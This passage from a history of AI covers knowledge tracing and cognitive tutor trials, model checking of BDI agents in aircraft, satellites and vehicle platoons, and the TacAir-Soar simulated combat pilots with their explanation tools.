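Model tracing follows a student through one problem. Knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson (1994) set out in *Knowledge tracing*, estimates from many problems whether the student has learned each rule. It uses four numbers per rule:

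- L, the probability that the student already knows the rule
- S, the probability of a slip, which is a mistake by a student who knows the rule
- G, the probability of a correct guess by a student who doesn't know it
- T, the probability of learning the rule at each attempt

After each answer, the tutor uses Bayes' theorem to revise L, then adds the chance that the student has just learned the rule:

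```
after a correct answer:  K = L(1 - S) / [L(1 - S) + (1 - L)G]
after a wrong answer:    K = L × S / [L × S + (1 - L)(1 - G)]
then:                    new L = K + (1 - K)T
```

Suppose L is 0.4, S is 0.1, G is 0.2 and T is 0.15, and the student answers correctly. The probability of knowing the rule and answering correctly is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The probability of not knowing it and guessing correctly is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. So the probability that the student knew the rule is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. Adding the chance of learning it on this attempt gives 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.79.

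The tutor counts a rule as mastered when L reaches 0.95. With these settings, two correct answers are just enough, but a student who starts with a mistake then needs three:

| Answers so far | Probability that the student knows the rule |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Right | 0.79 |
| Right, right | 0.95 |
| Wrong | 0.22 |
| Wrong, right | 0.62 |
| Wrong, right, right | 0.90 |
| Wrong, right, right, right | 0.98 |

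Students can see these estimates as a row of bars, one for each rule. A teacher who disagrees with an estimate can look at the answers it is based on and redo the arithmetic.

The label on the bar is less well supported. Suppose L starts at 0.3 instead of 0.4 and G is 0.3 instead of 0.2. The model still predicts the same average class accuracy for each attempt, starting at 48% on the first. But after two correct answers it estimates 0.86 for the student instead of 0.95, so the student has to keep practicing. The class's average learning curve can't distinguish these two versions, though the order of individual students' right and wrong answers can help. The model also assumes that students never forget a rule once they have learned it.

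There is good evidence that the rules correspond to something students learn. In the programming language LISP, several different rules can lead a student to type the same symbol. Anderson and colleagues found that students improved with practice on a particular rule, not on the symbol. The mastery estimates also predicted which exercises students would solve on a later test. These results support ACT-style production rules better than most of the response-time fits do, because the tutors recorded the individual steps students took.

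### What the early tutors taught, and how

In the 1986–87 school year, high school students who each had the geometry tutor to themselves scored 14 points higher on an 80-point test of proofs than similar students who had the same teacher but no tutor. For students who shared a computer in pairs, the advantage was 4 points, which could have been due to chance. An algebra tutor tested the next year made no difference. Anderson and colleagues mainly blamed its screen, which broke problems into boxes that looked nothing like the line-by-line algebra on the test.

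The most informative experiment compared four versions of the LISP tutor, all with the same screen, text and exercises. One corrected every mistake immediately, one only flagged mistakes, and one gave feedback when students asked for it. The fourth indicated only whether a solution was correct. The first three groups averaged 55%, 55% and 58% on the tests that followed, and the fourth averaged 43%. The fourth group also took about three times as long as the first and still failed to solve a quarter of the exercises. This comparison isolates the effect of the help that the rules provide, which the later school trials could not do.

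But explaining mistakes did not always help students learn more. In another experiment, some students got a message explaining each mistake, while others learned only that they had made one. The explanations helped students correct their mistakes sooner, but the students who got them then scored 90% on a quiz and 76% on the final exam, compared with 91% and 80% for the others. In geometry, Jean McKendree found a lasting benefit, but only after carefully rewriting the messages to suit each problem. A readable model makes it easy to attach explanations to mistakes, but a person still has to write explanations that teach.

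### Pittsburgh, 1993–94

PAT went into three Pittsburgh high schools together with a new algebra curriculum that local teachers had written around real situations, such as comparing the prices of two truck rental companies. In 1993–94, 470 students in 20 classes took the new course and used PAT for about 25 of their 180 class periods. Koedinger and colleagues compared them with 120 students in five ordinary algebra classes:

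| Test | Ordinary classes, % correct | Classes with PAT, % correct | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa Algebra Aptitude | 46 | 52 | 0.3 |
| Part of the math SAT | 27 | 32 | 0.3 |
| Real-world problem situations | 22 | 39 | 0.7 |
| Translating between words, graphs and equations | 15 | 37 | 1.2 |

The researchers summarize this as relative gains of 15% on the two standardized tests and 100% on the other two. On the Iowa test, the 15% corresponds to six percentage points, and the SAT difference was not statistically significant. The researchers designed the other two tests to match the new curriculum, so students who had followed it had an obvious advantage.

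The classes were not assigned at random, although the students who used PAT had slightly lower math grades from the year before, which makes the result more impressive. Many students also missed the end-of-year tests. The larger problem is that the experimental classes got a new curriculum and a tutor at the same time. Koedinger and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that they wanted to establish that the whole package worked before testing its parts.

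### The RAND trial

Cognitive tutors spread quickly after this, reaching about 150 schools by 1999–2000. In 2007 the US Department of Education paid the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to run a much stronger test. It covered 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven states (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018, *Mastery Learning in Practice*). The researchers matched similar schools, then chose at random which would switch to Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a textbook and software course from the company Carnegie Learning. The others kept their existing algebra course. The schools that switched got only the support an ordinary customer would get.

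Each school took part for two years, with different students each year. Sales and Pane (2017), in *The Role of Mastery Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, give the estimated effects on an algebra test, in standard deviations with 95% margins of error:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| High schools | −0.10 ± 0.2 | 0.22 ± 0.2 |
| Middle schools | −0.03 ± 0.2 | 0.19 ± 0.3 |

Only the second-year result for high schools was statistically significant. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale* equates it to moving a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The estimate for middle schools that year was almost as large, but it came from far fewer students, so it is consistent with either a useful effect or no effect.

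Even the high school result is close to the threshold for statistical significance. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016), a US government review of the trial, reports a significant positive effect. Its review of a later RAND paper on the same high schools, *Addendum to effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016), reports no significant effect in either year.

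An effect of 0.2 in ordinary schools is worthwhile, but it is much smaller than the early laboratory results, and the schools saw no benefit in their first year of using the tutor. Anderson and colleagues had noticed by 1995 that teachers took about a year to become comfortable with a tutor, which may explain the delay.

### Did the model of the student cause the gain?

The software recorded what students did, so researchers can check whether they used it as intended. Students were supposed to stay on each section until the tutor estimated that they had mastered its rules. Israni and colleagues examined records from 18 high schools and found that students had mastered about 85% of the sections they worked on in the first year and 81% in the second. In most of the other sections, students ran out of problems and the software moved them on. Sometimes a teacher moved a student, or a whole class,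 to another topic.

The benefit appeared in the second year, when schools followed the design less closely. Many schools had asked for the topics in a different order, and the median student's time on the software fell from 33 hours to 24. If the tutor's estimates of mastery were driving the gain, one would expect a larger benefit in the first year.

Sales and Pane looked for the same connection among students, asking whether those more likely to master sections gained more from the course. They estimated this likelihood for each student, including students in the comparison schools who had never used the software. Students more likely to master sections seemed to gain slightly less, though the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no difference. These students also tended to start out stronger at algebra, so the course may simply have helped weaker students more.

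One contrary finding is that students whose teachers moved them on before they had mastered a section scored about 0.15 standard deviations lower than classmates with similar backgrounds. But these students may already have been falling behind in ways that the earlier test scores didn't show.

None of this is evidence against model tracing, which gave students feedback on every step whether or not they went on to master the section. The same was true in Pittsburgh, where PAT chose problems based on its estimates of what students knew, but everyone moved to the next lesson after three or four class periods. So if the readable model helped in these schools, it probably helped mainly by checking steps and giving hints. *Multimedia learning with cognitive tutors* (2026) also attributes part of the effectiveness of tutoring systems to guidance on each step.

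The trial can't show how much the software contributed, because the schools also got new textbooks, new teaching methods and four days of teacher training. RAND noted that it could not separate the software's effect from that of the rest of the program, according to K-12 Dive. Sales, Prihar and colleagues later broke the results down by test question in *The Effect of an Intelligent Tutor on Performance on Specific Posttest Problems*. In the first year, high school students who took the course did worse on several questions about manipulating algebraic expressions. In the second year that deficit disappeared, and they did better on questions about the graphs of functions. A change in what teachers emphasized could produce this pattern even if the software's model of the student had no effect.

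### Tutors without rules

Cognitive tutors were expensive to build because somebody with AI programming skills had to write the rules. In *A New Paradigm for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Aleven, McLaren and colleagues (2009) describe a cheaper kind, the example-tracing tutor. The tutor's author solves a problem on the screen in each acceptable way, and the software records the steps as a branching diagram. The author then marks which steps a student may take in a different order and which other answers are acceptable, and adds hints and messages for common mistakes.

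Aleven and colleagues estimate that their authoring tools cut the cost of developing a tutoring system by a factor of four to eight. They base this on records from many projects, but the figures for earlier systems are historical estimates, not results from a controlled comparison. The tools don't require programming, and more than 400 people had used them by 2009.

Students often can't tell whether a tutor uses a diagram or rules. For 2x + 6 = 14, a diagram containing the first three steps in the table above would produce the same responses as the rules. The diagram is just as readable, but it covers only one problem or a family of nearly identical ones, whereas rules can respond to equations that nobody has worked through in advance. Aleven and colleagues agree that rules are more flexible, but say tutors don't always need that flexibility.

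Tutors can also use constraints instead of modeling human steps. Aleven (2010) contrasts rules that generate a solution with constraints that every correct solution must satisfy. For example, a constraint might require both sides of an equation to stay equal for the same x, which 2x = 20 violates. Tutors built on constraints have also succeeded in classrooms. Some successful tutors therefore needed only readable knowledge about a task, not a program that reasons through the task as a student would.

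Cognitive Tutors remained in wide use. More than 2,600 US schools had them by 2009, and Carnegie Learning later released an updated version called MATHia.

### A neural network predicts the next answer

Knowledge tracing also led to a direct comparison between a readable model and a learned one, because both can predict whether a student will get the next question right. In the example above, a student with one correct answer has a 79% chance of knowing the rule. Allowing for slips and guesses, the model predicts a 75% chance of another correct answer.

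Chris Piech and colleagues (2015) replaced this calculation with a neural network in *Deep Knowledge Tracing*. The network takes a student's sequence of questions and results as input and learns what to keep track of. It has no number that stands for knowing a particular rule. Piech and colleagues reported that it predicted students' answers far better than Bayesian knowledge tracing did.

Mohammad Khajah, Robert Lindsey and Michael Mozer (2016) suspected that the Bayesian model did worse than the network because it left out obvious facts about students. They extended it to allow for forgetting, differences in ability between students, and groups of related questions that the experts' labels had missed. The extended model did nearly as well as the network. Most of the network's advantage therefore came from patterns that people could name and add to a readable model, once the network's success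 had given them a reason to look.

In the last of these extensions, an algorithm groups the questions and nobody names the skill that each group represents, so a teacher may see that a student has an 80% chance of knowing skill 14 without learning what to teach. The other two extensions avoid this problem because forgetting and ability have clear meanings. Researchers have kept working on both kinds of extension, and *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* combines automatic grouping with a richer account of ability.

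Better predictions don't necessarily make a better tutor either. A network could accurately predict that a student will fail the next equation from the student's failure on the last five. To help, a tutor also has to recognize that the student keeps writing 2x = 20 and give useful feedback on it.

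## Agents built on beliefs, desires and intentions, and proofs about them, 1987 to 2026

None of the programs described so far came with a proof of what it would do in a new situation. The work that comes closest to providing one began in philosophy. Bratman (1987) treated an intention as a commitment within a larger, still incomplete plan.

A person can want both to visit a friend in another city on Friday and to have lunch at home that day. Once they intend to make the trip, however, they have to work out how to get there, they stop considering lunch at home, and on Friday they leave for the station. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, says more generally that plans pose problems of means, filter the possible solutions and guide action.

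*Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) formalized intention in logic by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. The idea also suited programmers, because an agent with intentions can carry on with a plan it has already chosen, whereas a production system reconsiders everything on every cycle.

### From commitment to a program

In 1987 Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky introduced the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), an early belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which is a program that chooses plans using explicit records of what it believes, wants and has committed to do. Rao and Georgeff (1995) report that many system builders saw little practical relevance in the logics of belief and intention, which computers could not evaluate efficiently.

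In 1996 Anand Rao reduced PRS to a small language, AgentSpeak, with four main parts:

- **Beliefs** record the agent's information about its surroundings.
- **Events** are changes, such as a new belief or a new goal.
- **The plan library** holds plans that people have written. Each has a trigger, a context condition that must be true, and a list of steps.
- **Intentions** are stacks of partly finished plans.

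On each cycle the agent updates its beliefs, takes an event, and finds the plans whose trigger matches it and whose context condition is true. It puts one of them on a stack and carries out one step of one intention. An event from outside starts a new stack. If a plan adopts a goal of its own, the plan for that goal goes on top of the same stack.

Here is an invented plan library for an uncrewed aircraft that meets another aircraft:

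| Plan | Trigger | Context condition | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVOID | The detector reports an aircraft nearby | The flight phase is "cruise" | Set the phase to "avoid", then adopt the goal "get clear" |
| TURN | New goal "get clear" | The agent has an avoidance route | Follow the route |
| ASK | New goal "get clear" | The agent has no avoidance route | Request a route, wait for it, then follow it |
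| RESUME | The detector reports that the sky is clear | The flight phase is "avoid" | Set the phase to "cruise" |

The aircraft is on its way to deliver a parcel when the detector reports a plane ahead:

| Step | What happens | Avoidance stack, top plan first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The report triggers AVOID, which starts a new intention | AVOID |
| 2 | AVOID sets the phase to "avoid" | AVOID |
| 3 | AVOID adopts the goal "get clear", and the agent selects ASK because it has no route | ASK, AVOID |
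| 4 | ASK requests a route and waits | ASK, AVOID |
| 5 | The route arrives, ASK follows it, and both plans finish | Empty |
| 6 | The detector reports a clear sky, and RESUME sets the phase to "cruise" | RESUME, then empty |

The intention to deliver the parcel stays on its own stack throughout, so the agent can return to it.

This trace gives a good explanation of why the aircraft turned: it was cruising and believed that a plane was nearby. But Webster, Cameron and colleagues call this vocabulary metaphorical in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, and say they use it because people tend to think in these terms. BDI agents borrow the way people explain one another's actions. Unlike ACT-R, they aren't meant to reproduce the timing and mistakes of human thought, so they are only partial evidence about humanlike reasoning.

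### Checking every case

Model checking is an automatic search through all reachable states of a program or model to prove that a stated property holds. Webster and colleagues checked this property of an aircraft agent:

```
□ (B intruderAircraft → ◇ B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))
```

The square means "always", the diamond means "eventually", and B means "the agent believes". Whenever the agent believes that there is an intruder, it must eventually believe that it is in the emergency avoidance phase.

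The invented program above fails this test. If the intruder appears while the aircraft is coming in to land, the phase isn't "cruise" and no plan applies. A model checker would report the sequence of events that leads to the failure, and a programmer could then widen AVOID's context condition.

The program has another fault. No plan deletes the avoidance route after use, so at the next encounter the agent still believes that it has a route, and TURN follows the old one, which was for a different aircraft in a different place. The property still holds because it mentions only the flight phase, so proving it doesn't rule out this fault.

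The main tool for checking BDI agents is AJPF. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) applies it to several agents written in Gwendolen, a BDI language similar to AgentSpeak. AJPF extends Java PathFinder, a NASA program that runs Java code and tries every possibility wherever more than one thing could happen next. AJPF therefore checks the agent's actual code, not a separate description of it.

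Most of the possibilities AJPF checks come from the agent's surroundings. People first list the perceptions and messages that the agent could receive. Each time the agent acts, AJPF tries every combination of them. Three yes-or-no perceptions give 8 combinations, so five actions give 32,768 possible histories, although many lead to the same state. The check leaves out engines, wind and everything else that varies continuously, and it treats the agent's reasoning as instantaneous.

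Cherniak argued that exhaustive testing was hopeless for a program as large as a mind. AJPF's exhaustive search is practical only because the agents are small and people keep the list of perceptions short.

### Satellites, aircraft and platoons

| Agent | What the check proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite whose thrusters never fail | It eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
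| Satellite with one thruster that may fail but is always repairable | The same | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| Satellite with three thrusters that may fail | It eventually believes it is holding its position or has a broken thruster | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| Uncrewed aircraft | It eventually deletes each fuel reading | 365 | 1 hour 59 minutes |
| Vehicle joining a platoon | It never starts to change lane without permission | Not reported | About 12 hours |

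The satellite results all assume that the satellite gets a plan when it asks for one, and the first two also assume that carrying out the plan works. Dennis and colleagues could not prove the second result with all three thrusters able to fail, because the number of states became too large. The checks still led the team to add plans for awkward cases that earlier tests in simulation and on physical satellite models had missed, such as a thruster that breaks again just after a repair.

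Webster and colleagues found a similar fault in the agent flying their simulated aircraft. The agent received fuel readings at three points in a flight but deleted them at only two, so it could believe two different fuel levels at once and approve a route the aircraft didn't have enough fuel to fly. Simulated flights hadn't exposed the fault because the aircraft always carried plenty of fuel. AJPF found a failing case in under six minutes. After the repair, AJPF took almost two hours to confirm that no failing cases remained, executing about 1.7 billion Java instructions to explore just 365 states.

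This fault is like the outdated power total in the cabinet program, where each rule was reasonable but their interaction caused the mistake. Model checking can therefore reveal some of the whole program's behavior that reading the rules one at a time can't. A maintainer can change a plan and rerun the check without thinking of every interaction in advance.

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) studies vehicles that follow one another closely behind a professional driver. To join the middle of the line, a vehicle sends the leader a request for permission, and the leader instructs another vehicle to open a gap of about 17 meters. The joining vehicle's driver then changes lane by hand. Next, the vehicle's agent turns on automatic speed control, then automatic steering once the vehicle is within 20 meters of the one in front.

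AJPF could check one agent at a time but was too slow for the whole platoon, and it couldn't handle timing. Kamali and colleagues therefore hand-built a simpler model that kept each agent's messages and delays but left out its reasoning. A faster checker, Uppaal, proved properties of a leader and three other vehicles in under three seconds. One property was that a vehicle takes between 50 and 90 seconds to join the platoon, given engineers' estimates of how long each maneuver takes.

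The agent checked with AJPF had no procedures for handling communication delays by deciding when to keep the platoon together and when to break it up. With these procedures added, AJPF could not verify any property. This is a serious limitation because a real platoon would need the procedures.

Dividing the system into parts made later changes easier. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) describes a follow-up that reused the agent program with minor changes and did not have to repeat the earlier platooning proofs.

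### When every option is bad

Webster and colleagues note that the safest action may sometimes be to break one of the Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots follow. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) addressed such decisions in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), they proved that an agent selects the most ethical plan available under a specified policy.

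Suppose an aircraft is losing power and can land on a road or in a field of cattle. If the policy ranks harm to people as worse than harm to animals, a checker can prove that the agent never picks the road when it believes that people are on it and the field is available. People still have to choose the ranking, and the proof can't show that they chose well. The agent also needs to know what each option would lead to. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applied the method to a "governor" that predicts the results of a robot's options and selects the most ethical ones.

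### A copilot written in Soar

Researchers have also checked agents built on cognitive architectures. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes a copilot written in Soar for short passenger flights over cities and tested in a flight simulator. The copilot tells the pilot if the satellite navigation disagrees with the aircraft's other two position sensors, and it should switch sensors only if the pilot agrees.

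They wrote a program that translates Soar rules into the language of the model checker nuXmv. One rule proposes the takeoff operator if the aircraft is in its takeoff state and flying vertically with its throttle below 0.9. In the translation, these conditions become one case in a definition of which operator comes next. The team ran 24 queries about the faulty sensor and 26 about an aborted landing.

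They found nine errors through these checks and a separate analysis of the human-machine team. Five were in the copilot's design, two in the translation, one in the copilot's requirements and one in what the team expected of the pilot. For example, the copilot had rules for a throttle below 0.9 and above 0.9 but not for exactly 0.9, which allowed the throttle to exceed its maximum of 1.0. The copilot also failed to check that the sensor it was about to recommend was reliable.

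The translation errors show the advantage of checking the original code, as AJPF does. Soar doesn't require programmers to declare whether a variable holds a whole number, a decimal or a word, so the translator has to infer it. One wrong inference made nuXmv accept properties that should have failed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues noticed and corrected this, but a less obvious mistake could leave people with a proof that holds for the translation and not for the Soar program they run.

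The translator also simplified Soar's preferences, which can rank operators in many ways, by only distinguishing operators with priority from those without it. It didn't cover learning, which the team left for future work. This is a large omission because Soar's ability to write its own rules is one of its main attractions. If Soar learned a new rule during a flight, the earlier proof might not apply to the changed program.

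### A proof about beliefs

If the detector misses another aircraft, the agent never believes there is an intruder, so the property about emergency avoidance holds even if the two aircraft collide.

Dennis and colleagues say that their guarantees concern an agent's decisions, not its effects on the world. In one example, a rescue robot searches a grid of nine squares. They proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will find the person, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still.

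The usual reply is that other methods cover the rest. Engineers can test perception separately and add runtime monitors, programs that check the system as it runs and raise an alarm if an assumption fails. Stating the assumptions openly helps engineers decide what to test and monitor. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) cites work in which researchers tried runtime checks on robots that grasp space debris.

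But a monitor needs its own source of information. The Soar copilot has a simple check of this kind, which counts a position sensor as reliable if it roughly agrees with at least one of the other two. This works if one sensor fails, but if two fail in the same way, the copilot counts both as reliable and warns the pilot about the only correct one. A monitor also has to raise the alarm early enough for somebody to act, and a warning that two aircraft are already too close may come too late.

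Separate tests of perception only measure how often it succeeds. If a detector detects 999 out of 1,000 aircraft in tests, a proof about the agent's decisions can establish that it responds properly in those 999 cases. The combined guarantee is statistical and depends on real encounters resembling the tests. The agent's decisions can also change what its sensors pick up. A camera that works well in level flight may lose the other aircraft from view when the agent banks to avoid it.

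Webster and colleagues tried to include part of the physical world in the proof. They gave AJPF a simple model of two aircraft approaching head-on and proved that the agent keeps at least 500 feet away for about 1,000 different sensor ranges. At the longest range, the aircraft in that model passed 1,129 feet apart, but a detailed flight simulator gave 820 feet for the same encounter. The simple model assumed that aircraft turn instantly. With gradual turns, it gave 929 feet, still 109 feet more than the simulator. The aircraft stayed at least 500 feet apart in both programs, but with a smaller margin, the simple model could have been used to prove an unsafe maneuver safe.

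The reply is therefore sound as engineering advice, but it doesn't extend the proof to the whole system. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) calls checking an aircraft's agent against the Rules of the Air "necessary, though not sufficient". Those rules run to about 15,000 words and parts of them are ambiguous, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) considers formalizing them all impractical. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) judges full formal verification unrealistic for complete, complex systems, partly because some of their components aren't symbolic.

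### Language models inside BDI agents

BDI agents have had some use outside the laboratory. In the 1990s, for example, Georgeff and Rao's group tested a system called OASIS at Sydney airport, which helped schedule arriving aircraft. The verified agents described above stayed closer to research, running in simulators, on a satellite test rig and on small outdoor rovers.

Recent projects combine BDI agents with learned components. For example, a neural network that recognizes aircraft can supply beliefs without any change to the agent's plans. The proof about the agent's decisions still holds, so the only uncertainty is whether the beliefs are true.

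Plans are harder to predict and verify when a learned component helps to choose them. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes *NatBDI*, which lets developers write plans in a restricted form of English. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another then determines whether a plan's context condition follows from the agent's beliefs. The English makes plans easier to read, but a person can no longer tell from a plan exactly when it will apply. A model checker would have to allow for either result from the language model each time, so many useful properties would fail unless people assumed that the language model is always right.

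Other projects keep the language model and the BDI agent more separate. ChatBDI uses a language model as an interface between people and BDI agents. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) lets agents built with ASTRA, an existing agent programming toolkit, call language models, and reports that little work had yet combined language models with such toolkits.

*Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) describes a simulated child that helps train people to work on a child helpline. Written rules set the structure of the conversation, and a language model helps produce the dialogue. In the evaluation, the language model's dialogues were no worse than ones written by people. The researchers still recommend pairing a language model with a BDI system rather than replacing it, partly because language models have biases that could distort the simulated child. A person still has to design the rules, because the rules determine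 what the trainee is supposed to learn.

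## TacAir-Soar and simulated pilots, 1992 to 2026

The Soar copilot that Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked handled a few situations on short passenger flights. TacAir-Soar, a much larger Soar program, flew whole military missions in simulation. In October 1997 it flew every US fixed-wing aircraft in Synthetic Theater of War, a training exercise that ran for 48 continuous hours. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) says it could fly most of the US military's fixed-wing missions.

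TacAir-Soar is one of the best cases for the argument from precedent because its rules were readable, its behavior was humanlike, and it did a job that somebody needed done. The plan for the exercise included 722 sorties, each a single flight by one aircraft, which shows the scale of the job but not how many flights went as ordered.

### Writing a pilot

The military wanted simulated battles with about 50,000 vehicles but could have at most 1,000 people take part. Its existing programs could carry out simple maneuvers, but people had to manage the details, and each new human controller needed about six months of training. Trainees also learned to recognize automated opponents and exploit their weaknesses, according to Jones, Tambe and colleagues (1993), in *Intelligent Automated Agents for Flight Training Simulators*.

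TacAir-Soar's builders started work in 1992 and got their knowledge of tactics from former pilots and radar officers. They wanted the program to have the reasons for the tactics, not just a list of fixed instructions. One tactic is to approach well to one side of an enemy aircraft's path, so that the fighter has room to turn in behind the enemy for a short-range shot if its longer-range missiles miss. MYCIN's rule about tetracycline lacked a reason of this kind. Jones and colleagues expected that a program would cope better when something went wrong if it had the reasons for its tactics.

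But TacAir-Soar also had to act quickly. A pilot often has tens of seconds to plan an intercept at long range, but much less time to evade a missile. The builders therefore gave TacAir-Soar enough expert knowledge to choose most of its urgent actions directly, without reaching an impasse and working out the answer. By 1995 it had about 1,700 rules, which had taken a team about two years, including time spent learning about air combat. By the 1997 exercise it had about 5,200, not far short of XCON's 6,200.

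People wrote these rules by hand. Soar's learning mechanism played little part in the flying, and the builders expected it to be hard to use well in this setting. They were also modeling expert pilots, who would have little left to learn on routine missions.

### One intercept, goal by goal

Suppose two F-14 fighters are protecting an airfield, each with a TacAir-Soar pilot. Two MiG-29s approach. The F-14s' radar has a longer range, so the lead pilot sees the MiGs first, identifies them as hostile and decides to intercept. Most of the operators it selects are too broad to carry out in one step, so Soar starts a subproblem for each:

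| Operator | Purpose | Why it isn't finished |
|---|---|---|
| execute-mission | Protect the airfield for the ordered time | The time isn't up |
| intercept | Destroy the MiGs or drive them away | They are still coming |
| employ-missile | Use missiles against them | The F-14 isn't in position to fire |
| get-missile-LAR | Reach an area from which a missile can hit | The F-14 is too far away |
| cut-to-LS | Get about 10 km to the side of the nearer MiG's path | The F-14 is too close to the path |
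| just-turn | Turn the aircraft | Sends a new heading to the cockpit at once |

When the F-14 is far enough to the side, an operator that holds the distance replaces cut-to-LS. When the F-14 reaches a firing position, get-missile-LAR ends and Soar removes everything below it. If the MiG turns suddenly, rules can respond at any level, by changing the heading or dropping the whole approach. Anyone who reads the list from the bottom up can see why the aircraft is turning.

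But the list can also mislead. While it maneuvers, the pilot has to work out what the enemy is doing, because a certain kind of turn may mean the enemy has just fired a missile. Soar allowed only one stack of goals, so the builders put the operator for interpreting the enemy's maneuver underneath just-turn. A reader would naturally conclude that the pilot was interpreting the maneuver in order to turn. Soar also treated the interpretation as part of the turn, and discarded it whenever a goal higher in the stack changed. The BDI agents in the previous section avoid this problem by keeping a separate stack for each intention.

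Some of the work happened outside the rules. A rule originally calculated the distance from the enemy's path, but the builders moved that calculation into ordinary code to save time. The simulator also gave the pilot its altitude as a number, so the pilot never had to read a dial.

The builders also added some human limits by hand. TacAir-Soar could scan its instruments and operate switches faster than a person, so the builders inserted delays. They also restricted the simulated aircraft to turns a human body could withstand. These changes made the behavior more realistic, but they aren't evidence that the rules match how pilots reason. Jones and Laird write in *Constraints on the Design of a High-Level Model of Cognition* (1997) that functional concerns drove the design.

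### RoadRunner, July 1998

The next summer, TacAir-Soar flew alongside people in RoadRunner, a five-day US Air Force exercise that trained fighter crews in linked simulators. In *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison report that TacAir-Soar flew more than 200 sorties. None of the three was a neutral observer, since Nielsen was president of Soar Technology, a company founded to bring TacAir-Soar into military use, and the other two had worked on the project on the Air Force's side.

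TacAir-Soar's F-16s attacked air defenses and enemy airfields in the same formations as four human pilots in F-16 simulators. Escorts were supposed to keep enemy fighters away. On the first two days, the TacAir-Soar aircraft shot down more enemy aircraft than the trainees did. By the third day the two groups were about equal, and by the end of the week the trainees did their job well enough that the TacAir-Soar aircraft almost always reached their targets.

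The two groups were on the same side, so they weren't competing, and Nielsen and colleagues don't report how many kills or chances each group had. The early lead was also a sign that the missions were going badly. TacAir-Soar's aircraft were fighting because enemy fighters had got through, and they weren't bombing while they fought. Still, the agents could switch to a more urgent task without an operator's help, which the older programs could not do.

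Nielsen and colleagues also offer an anecdote as evidence of humanlike behavior. One human pilot lost track of the flight leader, joined up with a TacAir-Soar aircraft by mistake and flew with it for some distance until an exercise controller stepped in. This is very weak evidence, because the pilot saw a computer image of an F-16 during a confusing battle and had not been asked to judge whether a person or a program was flying it. A much simpler program that held a sensible course and speed might have fooled the same pilot. Pilots also sometimes join the wrong human leader, and nobody can say what this mistake means without knowing how often that happens. The laboratory's detailed displays showed good formation flying but jerky corrections.

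At COYOTE, a demonstration held the same year, a TacAir-Soar wingman drifted out of sight of its human leader, whose instructions had been imprecise. When the leader told it to turn to heading 270, it kept its course and asked for an authentication code, as procedure requires for an order from an unknown source. It obeyed once the leader gave the right code. Anyone who knew the procedure could have predicted this without reading the program's rules.

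Such conversations relied on fixed phrases. In *Communication with Intelligent Agents*, Nielsen, Koss and colleagues describe more than 200 message templates with blanks for details such as call signs and headings. TacAir-Soar couldn't understand a paraphrase unless somebody had written a template for it. This limitation mattered less because military radio language is already standardized, and new pilots at COYOTE needed only about five minutes to learn the vocabulary. The system's voice sounded like a computer, which some users thought was useful in training because they could tell which aircraft were synthetic.

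### Explaining what the pilot did

An agent's commanders need to know whether it did the right thing for the right reason. TacAir-Soar's builders linked its rules to the doctrine, documents and interviews behind them, so a maintainer could look there for the reasons that were missing from MYCIN. But the links don't show how the rules interact.

Users could also inspect an agent's decisions while it flew. After the 1998 exercises, the experts who evaluated the agents wanted more insight into those decisions than the raw inputs gave them. Soar Technology responded with the Situational Awareness Panel, which displays what the agent has noticed, partly as a radar picture, alongside its current goals.

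An earlier program had let the agents answer questions. Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, describes Debrief, which worked after a mission was over. Like Clancey, Johnson considered lists of fired rules poor explanations. Suppose a user asks why the agent started using its weapons:

1. Debrief recalls the situation, using records of what changed during the flight.
2. It reruns the decision without connecting it to the simulator, and checks that the agent makes the same choice.
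3. It removes one fact and reruns the decision. If the agent now does something else, that fact mattered.
4. It repeats this for other facts and puts the ones that mattered into sentences.

In this example, Debrief needed seven reruns with altered facts. The facts that mattered included the other aircraft's hostile status, the agent's radar contact and choice of approach, and rules of engagement that allowed an attack. Debrief also listed flying closer as something the agent might have done in a slightly different situation. The user could then ask why the agent believed it was allowed to attack. The answer was that the agent knew the aircraft was hostile, had identified it electronically and had confirmation from a radar plane.

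Debrief did all this without reading the agent's rules, since Soar doesn't allow that. It needed only accurately named facts and a decision it could rerun. The same method would work on a neural network that took the same named facts as input. Debrief's success is therefore better evidence for the value of legibility of meaning than of production rules.

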